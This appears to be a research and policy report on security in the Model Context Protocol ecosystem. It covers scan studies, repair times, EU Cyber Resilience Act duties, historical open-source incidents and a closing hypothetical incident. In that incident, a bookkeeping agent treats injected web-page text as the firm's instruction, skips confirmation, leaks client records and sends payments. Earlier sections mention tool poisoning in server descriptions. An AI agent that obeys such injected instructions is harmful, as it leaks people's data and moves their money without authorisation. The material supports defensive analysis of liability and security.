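| Chen and colleagues | 64,611 | Existing scanners flagged 96.89% as risky | Fewer than half of sampled alerts were real |
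| Trend Micro | 19,000 | Just over 15,000 suspected flaws after a first filter | A second AI model kept 438 of 2,287 for manual review |
| Zha and colleagues | 10,121 | 27,123 suspected flaws | Analysts reproduced 124 of 150 |

The researchers behind the 7.2% and 96.89% figures used different tools and definitions, so the rise does not mean that servers became worse. Hasan and colleagues used SonarQube, a general code checker that looks for known patterns. They also ran mcp-scan, a specialised scanner, on 73 servers and found signs of tool poisoning (malicious instructions in a tool's description) in four of them, or 5.5%. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested the same scanner on 120 servers built to be malicious, and it caught only four. The early figures are therefore probably too low, while the 96.89% figure is far too high.

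Hasan and colleagues found no vulnerabilities in the 61 "official" servers, which companies maintain for their platforms. This fits the argument that a company with a product to protect takes more care. But SonarQube, the scanner they used, misses many vulnerabilities, and He and colleagues later counted three critical flaws in Anthropic's server for Git, a system that tracks changes to code.

Zha and colleagues looked for a problem that checks of individual tools can miss. In their example, a server has one tool that runs commands but blocks dangerous ones, and another that writes files. An attacker can write a forbidden command into a file and then ask the first tool to run that file. Analysts tested 20 reports of such combinations and reproduced 19. But Zha and colleagues stress that the total of 27,123 counts suspected flaws, not confirmed ones.

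### Servers without a login

A missing login is easier to verify than a suspected coding error. Zhou and colleagues contacted each server and recorded whether it offered its tools without requiring a login. Most of the open servers they examined more closely were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records from an internal business system.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that 91.8% of the servers tested lacked OAuth, the standard method for letting an application use someone's account without their password. But a server without OAuth may still require a secret key. In Zhou and colleagues' study, about 70% of the servers lacked OAuth, but 29% of all the servers in the study used keys or similar tokens instead.

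Using OAuth did not make a server safe. Zhou and colleagues could fully test only 119 of 2,428 OAuth servers, and they found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. The result may not hold for the rest.

The login problem predates the transfer. Anthropic's first MCP specification, in November 2024, did not require remote servers to authenticate callers. The company added and tightened login rules in March, June and November 2025, all before the transfer. Anthropic therefore made both the original omission and most of the correction while it owned MCP, though many servers still did not require a login.

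### How long repairs take

The best data on repair times come from Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*. They followed 53 publicly reported vulnerabilities in 45 open-source servers.

| Outcome | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Developer repaired it as a high priority | 33 |
| Developer repaired it as a low priority | 8 |
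| Developer replied but did not repair it | 9 |
| No response | 3 |

The 41 repairs took an average of 37.3 days from the first public report. Four of them failed to stop the attack, so developers had fixed 37 of the 53 flaws, or 70%. The unrepaired flaws had been public for an average of 92.3 days when the study ended, and some may have stayed open much longer.

These figures probably overstate how well server developers in general respond to flaws. Shi and colleagues drew on official vulnerability records and on the issue pages of 100 popular projects, whose developers are more likely to respond than the author of a forgotten server. They also measured delays from the first public report, so any time between an earlier private warning and that report is not counted.

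Repairs were also large, changing an average of 204 lines of code, which may take a volunteer several evenings. The study covers only servers, so it does not show whether MCP's SDK maintainers became slower after December 2025.

### Abandoned servers and old versions

Many servers disappear before anyone could repair them. In Padilla's study, 41.6% of confirmed servers vanished within three days. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) reports that the share of working remote servers fell more slowly, from 72.7% to 52.0% over 12 weeks. The owner of an offline server may have moved it or ended a test rather than abandoned it. An offline server is also less dangerous to other people than one that keeps running without updates.

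In *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how many servers had adopted the July 2026 specification. They randomly chose 1,000 entries from the official registry and contacted the same addresses on 24 October and 24 November.

| Response | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| Old protocol only | 499 | 400 |
| Both old and new | 98 | 123 |
| New protocol only | 29 | 26 |
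| Login required, so version unknown | 292 | 275 |
| Unreachable | 40 | 119 |
| Other | 42 | 57 |

Among the servers whose version was visible, the share that supported only the old protocol fell from 79.7% to 72.9%. Much of the drop came from old servers going offline. Of the 422 old-protocol servers still visible a month later, only 27 had added the new protocol, and 16 of those were under a single domain. By contrast, the main SDKs were ready on release day. The specification sets no date for retiring old versions, so server developers have no deadline to upgrade.

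Some servers are much further behind. In November, 120 of the 523 servers that answered in the old format reported a version from before June 2025, when the specification began requiring servers to reject login tokens meant for other services. These servers may still perform that check, so an old version number suggests a possible weakness but doesn't prove one.

Slow adoption was already a problem under Anthropic. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, by Wang and colleagues, reports that in August 2025 only 95 of the 341 client applications it covered supported a newer method of connecting to remote servers. Clients and servers are not directly comparable, but the figure makes it hard to blame the foundation for the current delay.

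### What companies know about the Cyber Resilience Act

*2026 CRA Awareness and Readiness* (Lawson, 2026) reports on a survey that the Linux Foundation and OpenSSF ran in January 2026. Of 843 respondents, 66% were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with the Cyber Resilience Act, compared with 62% of 685 respondents a year earlier. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Of the 404 respondents who knew something about the Act, about 41% had not determined whether it applied to their organisation, and 54% did not understand the difference between a manufacturer and a steward.

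Between 194 and 219 respondents answered the questions for manufacturers.

| Manufacturers' practice or plan | Share |
|---|---|
| Regularly assess the security of open-source components | 34% |
| Wait passively for the original project to release security fixes | 51% |
| Patch components internally | 23% |
| Don't know whether they will contribute security fixes in future | 39% |
| Have decided not to | 20% |
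| Expect to comply fully by December 2027 | 41% |

Some of these plans may be unlawful from December 2027, when manufacturers will have to share their own fixes with a component's maintainers.

The Linux Foundation has an interest in these results because it is the probable steward of MCP's SDKs, it offers the training and tools that the report recommends, and it would benefit if companies followed the report's advice to support the projects they use. However, actual awareness may be even lower than the survey found, because the foundation recruited respondents through its own subscribers, partner communities and social media, and these people are likely to know more about open-source law than the average software company does.

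German figures also suggest that many companies use open-source software without helping to maintain it. The policy brief *Anerkennung und Besserstellung von Open-Source-Software-Stewards* (Schoo, Kroker and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2025 Open Source Monitor from Bitkom, a German digital industry association. About 73% of German companies use open-source components, 67% use them without changing the code, and only about half contribute to their development. The brief gives no sample size. It argues for tax relief and limits on liability for stewards, so Schoo and colleagues have a reason to stress how much companies take for free.

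### What stewards and volunteers report

Only 28 stewards answered the Linux Foundation's survey. Of these, 61% had a security policy for receiving and reporting problems, and the same share looked for vulnerabilities and fixed them. Half said they needed financial support, and 39% wanted legal help. With so few respondents, the share of all stewards with a policy could easily be 45% or 75%.

Lawson concludes that stewards are on track, but four in ten still lacked the kind of policy that will be their main duty. The report also measured important open-source projects, and their average score for having a clear security policy was 31%. Many of those projects may have no steward, so both figures can be right, but organisations may also overstate how good their own practices are.

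Among 109 non-commercial developers, 61% did not know whether the Act applied to their contributions, and 13% believed it did. This uncertainty could discourage people who have no duties under the Act, although 58% planned to continue as before.

The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), a charity that campaigns for free software, also surveyed people about the steward role. Its *Addressing your questions about the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that many are still unsure whether they should or want to become stewards, but gives no sample size or percentages. FSFE advises developers that no manufacturer can force them to take the role. If they decline, the manufacturer should find another component or maintain its own copy.

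This advice suits a volunteer better than the Linux Foundation, which cannot refuse the role while it gives a project sustained support.

### Whether integrators can do the checking

The Act's due-diligence rule works only if integrators know about it and can tell a safe component from a dangerous one. The surveys cast doubt on the first condition and the scans on the second. A scanner that flags 97% of servers does not help a company choose between them, and one that catches four malicious servers in 120 can leave a company wrongly believing the rest are safe. Searching the vulnerability database is not much easier, since He and colleagues had to discard four of every five records they found.

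Waiting for someone else to fix the problem is also risky. In Shi and colleagues' study, a company relying on a server's developer would have waited more than five weeks on average for a repair, and 12 of the 53 repairs had not arrived. An integrator can remove a dangerous server sooner, but only if it knows that its product uses the server.

Many companies lack a complete record of what their products contain. Only 32% of the manufacturers in the Linux Foundation's survey produced a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product, for everything they sold. Digital Watch's *ENISA finds Cyber Resilience Act driving SBOM adoption across industries* describes a late 2025 survey by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA found that the Act was increasing investment in these lists, but that companies still struggled with incomplete data and a shortage of skills. Even a complete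 list would normally leave out a remote MCP server that a customer adds after buying the product.

Most of these duties do not apply until December 2027, and companies often prepare late. The surveys show that integrators were not ready in early 2026, but integrators may still comply once authorities can fine them.

### A study that could detect dilution

None of these scans or surveys compares protocols held by foundations with protocols that companies kept. The closest evidence is Lawson's analysis of 12,863 open-source projects, in which those with more contributing organisations tended to have better security scores (a correlation of 0.57, where 1 is perfect). But projects with more contributors were also more valuable, and a valuable project may attract both contributors and security work whoever owns it. The number of contributors also doesn't show who owns a project, since a company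 can own one to which many others contribute.

A better study would measure how long maintainers take to fix flaws in specifications and SDKs, counting from the first private report. It would cover several transferred projects, such as MCP and A2A, for at least a year before and after each transfer. It would also cover similar SDKs that companies kept, because repair times can change for reasons unrelated to ownership. For example, Lawson reports that published vulnerabilities in open-source projects rose by 394% in the year to early 2026, partly because AI tools got better at finding them.

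Suppose the average repair time rose from 20 to 35 days for transferred projects and from 20 to 30 days for those that companies kept. The transfer would then account for about five of the 15 extra days. Researchers would also need to check that repair times in the two groups had followed similar trends before the transfer, since a company might give a project away because it had already lost interest.

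The main obstacle is the small number of flaws. If repair times had a standard deviation of 40 days, a study would need about 500 flaws in each of its four groups (transferred and kept projects, before and after) to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-day delay. Detecting a 40-day delay would take only about 32 per group. He et al. found five SDK flaws in MCP's first 15 months, so even a study that pooled many projects could probably detect only a severe loss of attention to security. Researchers could learn more in the meantime by counting the hours the donor's engineers spend on security before and after a transfer, though they would need the donor's cooperation.

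## What happened with earlier software run by foundations

Older open-source projects show what happens when shared code has a serious flaw or its maintainers leave. OpenSSL encrypts web traffic, Log4j records what Java programs are doing, xz Utils compresses files, and Ingress NGINX directs web traffic to applications running on Kubernetes. Only Ingress NGINX belongs to a project that a company gave away, Kubernetes, which Google donated in 2015. The other three show how widely used software fares when nobody has to pay for its security, but they cannot show what a transfer changes.

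| | OpenSSL (2014) | Log4j (2021) | xz Utils (2024) | Ingress NGINX (2025–26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who held it | A small team, with its own foundation to raise money | Apache Software Foundation | One volunteer, without a foundation | Kubernetes, under a branch of the Linux Foundation |
| Who paid for security | Almost nobody before the flaw; companies and donors afterwards | Nobody in particular; volunteers maintained it | Nobody | Nobody; one or two people worked in their free time |
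| Who fixed the flaw, and how fast | Google engineers wrote the fix; 6 days | Volunteer maintainers; 16 days | Linux distributors withdrew the bad versions within days | Maintainers fixed a serious flaw in 2025; no fixes after March 2026 |
| Legal consequences | None known for the project | None known for the foundation; a regulator warned companies using Log4j | None known for the maintainer | None known |

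### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

Heartbleed let attackers read passwords and private encryption keys from a server's memory. The flaw was in an OpenSSL version released in March 2012 but became public only on 7 April 2014. By then it exposed an estimated 24% to 55% of popular websites that used this kind of encryption, according to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020).

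OpenSSL's foundation received about $2,000 a year in donations and also sold support contracts. The project had no full-time developers, no policy for handling vulnerabilities and almost 1,500 open issues. More than a billion Android devices shipped in 2014 with OpenSSL as their default encryption library, so some very rich companies had a strong interest in its security. Google's engineers reported the flaw on 1 April and prepared the fix that OpenSSL released six days later, but neither Google nor any other large user had paid for enough routine work beforehand.

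The Linux Foundation created the Core Infrastructure Initiative only after the Heartbleed vulnerability in OpenSSL had done damage. The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and a code audit, and donations paid for another two developers. Code changes rose from about 46 a month to about 169, and from July 2014 a core team member had to review every submission.

The number of flaws reported in OpenSSL also rose, from an average of four a year before Heartbleed to 30 a year from 2014 to 2016. Only five of the 91 flaws reported in those three years were in code written after Heartbleed. OpenSSL had seemed safer earlier because fewer people were looking for flaws. A rise in reported flaws after a protocol moves to a foundation could likewise mean that its security work is improving.

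Walden compared trends before and after the event and found that most of the improvements lasted until at least 2019. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the publicity, which brought in volunteers at the same time. But it is good evidence that a foundation can rescue a neglected project if companies provide the money.

Large users could also make their own versions of OpenSSL. Google created BoringSSL for Android and Chrome, and the OpenBSD project created LibreSSL. A company dissatisfied with an MCP SDK could do the same, protecting its own products without improving the version everyone else uses.

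### Log4j and the limits of good procedures

Log4j had the support of an established foundation with clear rules for reviewing and approving code. Even so, in July 2013 its maintainers accepted a feature that let attackers run commands on a computer by getting it to record a specially written message. The feature's author had submitted the code only a day earlier. The flaw remained for more than eight years, although researchers demonstrated attacks using the same Java technology at a security conference in 2016.

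The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) concluded that a focused review by someone with the right security experience could have found the flaw in 2013, but that Log4j's volunteers did not have the resources for one. Apache's developers told the board, a US government panel of officials and industry experts, that automated testing would have missed the flaw.

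One US government department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks from the flaw, more than 400 times as long as a hypothetical 80-hour specialist review in 2013. In Calabresi's terms, the project could have prevented the harm most cheaply, but the people working on it did not have the money or expertise.

Apache's response was quick by comparison.

| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November | An engineer at Alibaba reports the flaw privately |
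| 29 November | Apache begins reviewing code for a fix in public |
| 6 December | Apache marks a test version as a candidate for release |
| 9 December | A Chinese security company posts about the flaw |
| 10 December | Apache publishes the corrected version, earlier than planned |

The public repair may have revealed the flaw. The Cyber Safety Review Board thought that the security company, or someone connected to it, might have found the flaw by studying the test version, but could not confirm this. Repairing open-source code in public carries the same risk whether a company or a foundation owns the code. MCP's private reporting channel reduces the risk only if maintainers also prepare the fix in private.

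After Apache published the corrected version, researchers found more flaws, and Apache issued three further upgrades to the current version of Log4j that month. Users often did not know that their programs contained Log4j, and Apache had no list of users to warn. The panel expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer, but it found less exploitation than many experts had predicted and knew of no significant attacks on critical infrastructure through Log4j.

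The panel did not assign blame, but the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, put pressure on the companies that used Log4j. In January 2022, it warned that it would pursue companies that failed to take reasonable steps to protect consumers' data from this flaw or similar ones (FTC, 2022). It cited the credit-reporting company Equifax, which had agreed to pay $700 million because it failed to install an available fix for a known vulnerability, exposing the data of 147 million people. That vulnerability was in Apache Struts, a project of the same foundation as Log4j.

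The Equifax case supports the view that legal responsibility belongs mainly to businesses that use free software, and a similar case over MCP would probably be brought against an integrator too. But the threat of legal action is most effective once a fix exists. It gave Log4j's users a strong reason to install the upgrade in December 2021, but had not given any of them enough reason to pay for a review in 2013.

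### xz Utils and the lone maintainer

In February 2024, a co-maintainer of xz Utils using the name Jia Tan, who had authority to publish releases, issued a version containing a hidden back door. It could have let an attacker run commands on many Linux computers through their remote login service. Lasse Collin had maintained the software for years as an unpaid hobby. Jia Tan began contributing in 2021 and gradually became a trusted co-maintainer, while other accounts pressed Collin to share control.

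Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the back door while investigating logins that took about half a second too long. He announced it on 29 March 2024, around five weeks after the first release that contained it. Linux distributors withdrew the affected versions within days, before most had included them in their stable editions.

A foundation might have helped by paying Collin, finding a second reviewer or checking who received release rights. But foundations don't automatically do these things, and one that recruits volunteers from around the world may also have trouble checking identities. A company can restrict release rights to its own employees, although an employee can also be malicious.

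MCP's core maintainers are better protected against this kind of attack than Collin was, because most of them are publicly identified employees of well-known companies. But many third-party MCP servers have only one developer, and someone could take over a popular server in the same way. The transfer of MCP did not affect this risk, because those servers never belonged to Anthropic.

### Ingress NGINX and the end of maintenance

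Ingress NGINX is the most worrying case for defenders of foundations. It is part of Kubernetes, which belongs to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), the part of the Linux Foundation responsible for cloud software. CNCF's members include some of the world's largest technology companies. About half of cloud-native environments relied on Ingress NGINX, according to Kubernetes' *Ingress NGINX* (2026), yet for several years one or two people had maintained it in their free time.

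The maintainers had repeatedly asked for help but never received enough. In March 2025, researchers disclosed a serious vulnerability, CVE-2025-1974. The makers of the NGINX web server, on which the tool is based, wrote on their blog that the year's security problems had made the shortage of resources clear. They were also recommending their own alternative.

Kubernetes' *Ingress NGINX Retirement* (2025) announced on 12 November that Ingress NGINX would receive best-effort maintenance until March 2026. After that, nobody would release fixes, even for newly discovered security flaws. Users had about four months to move, and none of the alternatives was a direct replacement. Existing installations would keep working, so a company that missed the announcement might not learn of the danger until someone attacked it.

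By January 2026, the Kubernetes committees thought it was no longer possible to maintain the software "even if resources did materialize". Some of its basic design decisions made security flaws worse, and years of postponed work had accumulated. OpenSSL had recovered once it received money and staff, so the two cases suggest that a foundation can sometimes rescue a neglected project but may also wait too long.

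Retiring ingress nginx was responsible, since announcing an end date is safer than pretending that someone is still checking the code. But it shifted the burden to users. CNCF's *ingress nginx retirement experience from end users* (2026) includes an account from a large technology company that was trying to remove the software from its systems. CNCF concludes that companies should keep engineers free for such events and assess a project's smaller parts as carefully as the project itself.

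No known law required anyone to keep maintaining Ingress NGINX. The Cyber Resilience Act would not have prevented the project's retirement either, though from December 2027 it will require manufacturers to deal with abandoned components in their own products.

A corporate owner could also have discontinued the software, as companies often do. A company that sold support for it might have owed customers more notice or further fixes, but that obligation would not apply to free code such as MCP's SDKs.

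### Studies of projects before and after a transfer

Successful projects are more likely than failing ones to move to a foundation, because companies choose what to donate and foundations choose what to accept. If a popular project keeps growing afterwards, the foundation may get credit for growth that would have happened anyway. Simply comparing activity before and after the transfer can also make a foundation look responsible for a decline it didn't cause. *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that companies donate AI projects partly to lower development costs. A company that wants to cut costs may withdraw its engineers whether or not it finds a foundation, so activity could fall after the transfer even if the transfer had no effect.

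The PyTorch study partly deals with these problems. Yue and Nagle followed 4,138 contributors from April 2020 to September 2023. They compared employees of outside companies with contributors who had no known company, and then compared PyTorch with TensorFlow, a similar framework that stayed with Google. The announcement of PyTorch's move surprised most outsiders, so their response is more informative than Meta's, since Meta chose the date.

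The rise of about 25% in outside companies' participation is uncertain because the estimate for the period after the announcement was too imprecise to rule out chance. The evidence is stronger for chip makers, because their participation rose by about 47% and TensorFlow saw no similar change.

Several of the study's other results are more worrying for security:

- Experienced Meta contributors left in unusual numbers just before the announcement.
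- Outside companies also tended to contribute less to the parts of the code where Meta cut back, so they did not simply take over its work.
- Companies that joined the governing board at the start did not contribute more afterwards. Microsoft and Amazon were among them.

Some of the work Meta stopped may have been unnecessary, but flaws could easily survive in a parser or login module that both Meta and the outsiders neglected. The result for board members also suggests that a long list of paying companies is a poor guide to who will do the repairs.

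A company can keep technical control of a project long after giving up formal ownership. In July 2024, almost two years after PyTorch moved to a foundation, only Meta employees could give final approval to code changes, because the public code was still tied to Meta's internal copy. Anthropic's continuing influence over MCP is therefore not unusual. Studies that start counting on the day of a transfer may also miss a later withdrawal by the donor.

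Yue and Nagle also cite research by O'Mahony and Karp on Eclipse, a programming tool that IBM gave up control of. Outside companies became more involved once collective governance was clear. Both projects attracted outsiders, but neither study measured how quickly maintainers fixed security flaws.

### What happens when a company keeps control

Keeping a project in a company does not guarantee steady support. Mozilla, the main sponsor of the programming language Rust, laid off staff in 2020. *Anchor Sponsor Firms in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2025) estimates that activity across Rust's open-source projects then fell below its earlier trend. Fewer new developers and projects arrived, but existing developers did not leave at an unusual rate. If Anthropic withdrew from a protocol, the protocol could similarly look healthy at first because its current maintainers stayed, but run short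 of people later.

A corporate owner can also drive outsiders away by making the licence more restrictive. *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (2024) examines three projects whose owners did this and compares them with their forks, the independent copies that other developers then created. Before the database Redis changed its licence, employees from 12 outside companies contributed to it regularly. Six months after the change, none of them still did, and most had begun working on Valkey, a fork under the Linux Foundation. The mix of contributors to Elasticsearch and Terraform changed much less, because the owners' employees already made well over 90% of the contributions.

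In a later study of the same three cases, Foster and Matt Germonprez found that owners used accusations of free riding to justify the licence changes. Such a change is less likely under a foundation, which benefits security if it keeps outside engineers involved. But three disputes cannot show how often owners close their licences, and the sample excludes companies that keep a project open without a dispute.

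### Whether money and foundation support improve security

Money seems to help mainly by letting existing contributors do more. *Measuring the Invisible* (2026) compares activity at projects that received public money through a programme called STF with an estimate of what it would have been without the money. The money increased the number of code changes that developers submitted and accepted, but had no statistically significant effect on the number of contributors, releases or closed issues. The estimates are rough, but they suggest that a grant alone would not have brought Ingress NGINX the new maintainers it needed.

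*Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security* (2026) compares the security practices of research software and Apache's projects using Scorecard, an automated tool that scores projects out of ten on measures such as code review and protection against unauthorised changes. The median score was 3.9 for Apache's projects and 2.9 for research software. Research projects maintained by a community or foundation scored 3.6.

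The study scored 5,937 research projects only once each, so it cannot rule out that foundations accept projects that already have better practices. The 3.6 figure also combines foundations with informal communities. Log4j shows that a good process can miss a dangerous feature if no reviewer has the relevant expertise.

### How far the comparison carries to agent protocols

MCP has wealthy members and salaried maintainers, so it is unlikely to end up in the position of OpenSSL in 2014 or xz Utils. If attackers began exploiting a flaw in its Python SDK, several companies could assign engineers to it the same day. Each has products at risk, and Google's help in fixing Heartbleed shows that a large user will act in an emergency even if it doesn't own the software.

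Ingress NGINX is a closer comparison because its parent foundation also had wealthy members. Their money and engineers did not reach the part of the project that needed them. MCP has ten official SDKs, and companies have more reason to maintain the popular Python and TypeScript versions than the rest. A less popular SDK could end up with one tired maintainer even as the Agentic AI Foundation's budget grew. The same could happen inside a company, but a manager there could assign someone to the SDK.

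MCP's twelve-month rule for removing features would not prevent this, because it does not require anyone to keep fixing an SDK. A minimum notice period before maintainers retire an SDK would address the problem more directly, if the foundation also set aside money to pay someone to maintain it until then.

Agent protocols change quickly, which makes older cases a less reliable guide to them. The Log4j flaw survived for eight years, while MCP is two years old and has had several major revisions. A rapid rewrite may remove an old flaw before anyone finds it, but it also gives reviewers less time to examine new code. Maintainers may also have to deal with flaws in the old and new designs at the same time.

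Losing experienced people also does more harm when a protocol changes fast. A new OpenSSL developer in 2014 could study a protocol that had been stable for years, while someone taking over an MCP SDK today has to learn both the July 2026 design and the session-based one that many servers still use. If Anthropic reassigned its maintainers, other members could afford to hire replacements, but the replacements might need months to learn why the code works as it does.

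## A hypothetical incident traced through every regime, and the proposed remedies

Each law covered so far deals with part of a security failure, such as reporting an attack or compensating an injured person. In a real failure, several would apply at once, and some losses might fall outside them all. This section follows every duty through a hypothetical incident, first with MCP at a foundation and then as if it were still at Anthropic.

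### The incident

A bookkeeping firm with 12 employees pays bills for its clients. It uses an agent, installed on its office computers, that can read client files and make payments. The agent's vendor, a software company with 80 employees, built it with MCP's Python SDK. A bookkeeper adds a free MCP server, written by a volunteer, to convert foreign invoices. The server copies exchange rates from a public web page.

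The SDK labels each piece of text the agent receives with its source. An invented flaw lets an attacker format an entry on the web page so that the SDK labels it as an instruction from the firm. The volunteer's server passes the entry on like any other exchange rate. The agent relies on the label, skips the confirmation screen, emails client records to the attacker and makes two payments. A retired teacher loses €2,000 and a bakery loses €40,000.

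The attack happens on 1 March 2027, when the firm is using an edition of the agent released that January, and again on 1 March 2028, when it is using a new edition from January 2028. All the parties are in an EU country that has adopted the new product liability rules. The agent is not a high-risk system under the AI Act, so the Act gives the vendor no security duties on either date.

### The attack in March 2027

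The vendor had no duty under the Cyber Resilience Act to check the SDK, because that duty starts in December 2027. The firm, however, must protect the teacher's data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and its contracts with both clients probably require reasonable care. But a 12-person bookkeeping firm is very unlikely to find a flaw in an SDK. In Calabresi's terms, the law puts the duty on one of the parties least able to prevent the harm cheaply.

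The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires the vendor to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attack. The vendor must also inform affected customers and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. It does not yet have to tell the SDK's maintainers, who have no reporting duty either. Other companies that use the same SDK may therefore hear nothing until someone chooses to warn them. The firm must report the theft of the teacher's records to the data protection authority.

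Neither client can use the Product Liability Directive, because the teacher's only harms are lost money and leaked data, and the bakery is a business. Their best claim is against the firm, which may have been careless in adding a stranger's server to a program that could make payments. The teacher could also seek compensation for the leak if the firm broke the GDPR. Banks generally must refund payments the account holder did not authorise, but the bank could argue that the clients authorised the firm and the firm authorised the agent. If the firm was careful and the bank refuses, both clients may have to bear the loss.

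A negligence claim against the SDK's owner would be difficult in either run. If one succeeded, MCP's small legal entity might not be able to pay the clients nearly as much as Anthropic could.

### The attack in March 2028

By March 2028, the vendor has to assess the new edition's security risks, including those from foreseeable uses such as adding other people's servers. It may have broken this duty by letting a label from the SDK switch off the confirmation screen. It also has to repair the agent, tell the SDK's maintainers about the flaw and share any patch it writes. An authority can fine the vendor for a breach, but the fine does not go to the teacher or the bakery.

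The owner's duties now depend on who the owner is. The SDK's probable steward is the foundation in one run and Anthropic in the other. OSADL, a German cooperative for open-source software in industry, supports the view that Anthropic would not have been a manufacturer. Its *In which cases does the CRA apply when own software is offered* (2026) treats a company's free component as probably commercial only if the company also sells it separately.

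Suppose a researcher tells the SDK's maintainers about the attack at noon on Monday, but the vendor finds out only at noon on Thursday. If Anthropic is the steward, it would have to warn the authorities by noon on Tuesday, because its engineers develop the SDK. If the foundation is the steward and doesn't help with development, the first mandatory warning could come from the vendor on Friday. The transfer would have delayed the warning by three days. There would be no delay if Anthropic's own installed applications contained the flaw, since Anthropic would have to report it as their manufacturer.

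Neither owner would have to warn the companies that use the SDK. Under Article 24, a steward has to inform users about severe incidents on systems it provides for development, such as a break-in at its code repository. That duty does not cover an exploited flaw in the code itself.

| | March 2027, either owner | March 2028, foundation | March 2028, Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent the attack | Firm | Firm and vendor; foundation needs a security policy | Firm and vendor; Anthropic needs a security policy |
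| Report it | Vendor; firm for personal data | As in 2027, plus the foundation if it helps develop the SDK | As in 2027, plus Anthropic |
| Repair the agent | Nobody | Vendor | Vendor |
| Repair the SDK | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Compensate the clients | Firm, if careless | Firm, if careless; possibly the vendor | Firm, if careless; possibly the vendor |

The vendor's duty to repair depends on the firm having the new edition. In general, the Act's full requirements do not cover software that first went on sale before 11 December 2027, unless the vendor later makes a substantial modification. According to Orrick, further downloads of the same version don't count as a new placement on the market. If the firm still had the January 2027 edition, the Act would require the vendor to report the attack but not to repair the agent. Even a substantial modification would bring only the modified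 part under the rules, according to the Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026).

### If the fault is in the specification

If the SDK contains no mistake, and MCP's specification instead tells every SDK to trust the sender's label, the vendor's position in 2028 is almost the same. Attackers are still exploiting a weakness in the vendor's agent, so it has to report the attack and protect its customers, for example by asking the bookkeeper to confirm every payment.

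The SDK's steward might also have to report the attack, because an SDK that follows a dangerous rule has the same weakness. But some vendors write their own message-handling code instead of using an SDK. Such a vendor could protect its own customers without telling MCP's core maintainers that the rule was dangerous, because the duty to report flaws to a component's maintainers would not cover the specification, which is not software.

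Nobody would have to correct the specification in either year, and this would also be true if Anthropic had kept MCP.

### If the agent is a remote service

If the vendor offered the agent only through a web browser, the Cyber Resilience Act would generally not apply. The vendor would instead come under Directive (EU) 2022/2555 (NIS2), which regulates the security of organisations rather than products. NIS2 covers sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure, and treats software that customers use over the internet as a form of cloud computing. It normally applies to companies with at least 50 employees, or with both annual turnover and a balance sheet above €10 million.

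With 80 employees, the vendor is large enough to be covered. It must manage risks to its systems, including those from suppliers, and have a process for handling vulnerabilities. It must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report a month later. Supervisors can give it binding instructions. For a company of this size, national law must set the maximum fine at no less than €7 million or 1.4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

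EU countries had to apply NIS2 from October 2024, though some adopted it late. In March 2027, the teacher and the bakery are better protected if the agent runs in a browser, because NIS2 already requires its vendor to manage the risk from the SDK. By March 2028, the installed version has an advantage for everyone else, because its vendor must share any patch with the SDK's maintainers, while NIS2 lets the browser version's vendor keep the patch to itself.

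A vendor with 20 employees and €3 million in turnover would usually be too small for NIS2, and its browser-only agent would also fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act. The firm would then be the only business in the incident with a clear duty to protect the clients. An installed agent that relies on its vendor's cloud service, however, can come under both laws. The Cybersecurity Coalition, which represents companies in the industry, complains that the European Commission's final guidance did not resolve this overlap. The overlap could mean extra paperwork for the vendor, but it doesn't leave a gap in the victims' protection.

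NIS2 does not regulate anyone merely for owning a free SDK, so the transfer of MCP makes no difference in this version of the incident.

### If the volunteer's server is the only cause

Now suppose the SDK and the agent work properly, but a mistake in the volunteer's code lets anyone who edits the exchange-rate page run commands on the firm's computer. The attacker copies the client records and sends the payments from there.

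The volunteer has no duties under the Cyber Resilience Act because they are an individual giving away free software. The clients could sue the volunteer for negligence under national law, but would have to show that the volunteer owed them a duty of care. A volunteer also probably couldn't pay €42,000.

Many older projects are in the same position. Most open-source projects have no steward, according to an industry working group's white paper described by heise. CPANSec, the security group for a Perl software archive that dates from 1995, told the Commission that no organisation in its community naturally fits the definition of a steward. It wants manufacturers to check, as part of their due diligence, whether a project can survive in the long term. That would help when a vendor chooses a component, but a bookkeeper who adds a server after buying the agent is not a manufacturer, so the requirement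 would not apply.

The vendor may still have some responsibility in 2028. Since it can foresee that customers will add servers, it may need to restrict what those servers can do on the computer. The firm is responsible for choosing the server, so the clients can still claim against the firm if it chose carelessly.

The teacher would be worse off if she used the agent at home and added the server herself, because there would be no firm to sue. If the vendor had taken reasonable precautions, nobody would owe her anything for the stolen money, whether a foundation or Anthropic owned MCP.

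### The gaps

| Missing duty | When | Did the transfer create the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the SDK for everyone who uses it | Both years | No |
| Warn every company that uses the SDK | Both years | No |
| Report attacks that only the SDK's developers know about | 2028, if the foundation does not help develop the SDK | Yes |
| Correct a dangerous rule in the specification | Both years | No |
| Repair an installed agent first sold before 11 December 2027 | Both years | No |
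| Secure a small vendor's browser-only agent | Both years | No |
| Repair a volunteer's server | Both years | No |
| Repay stolen money if the firm was careful or cannot pay | Both years | No, but a claim against the owner may have less money behind it |

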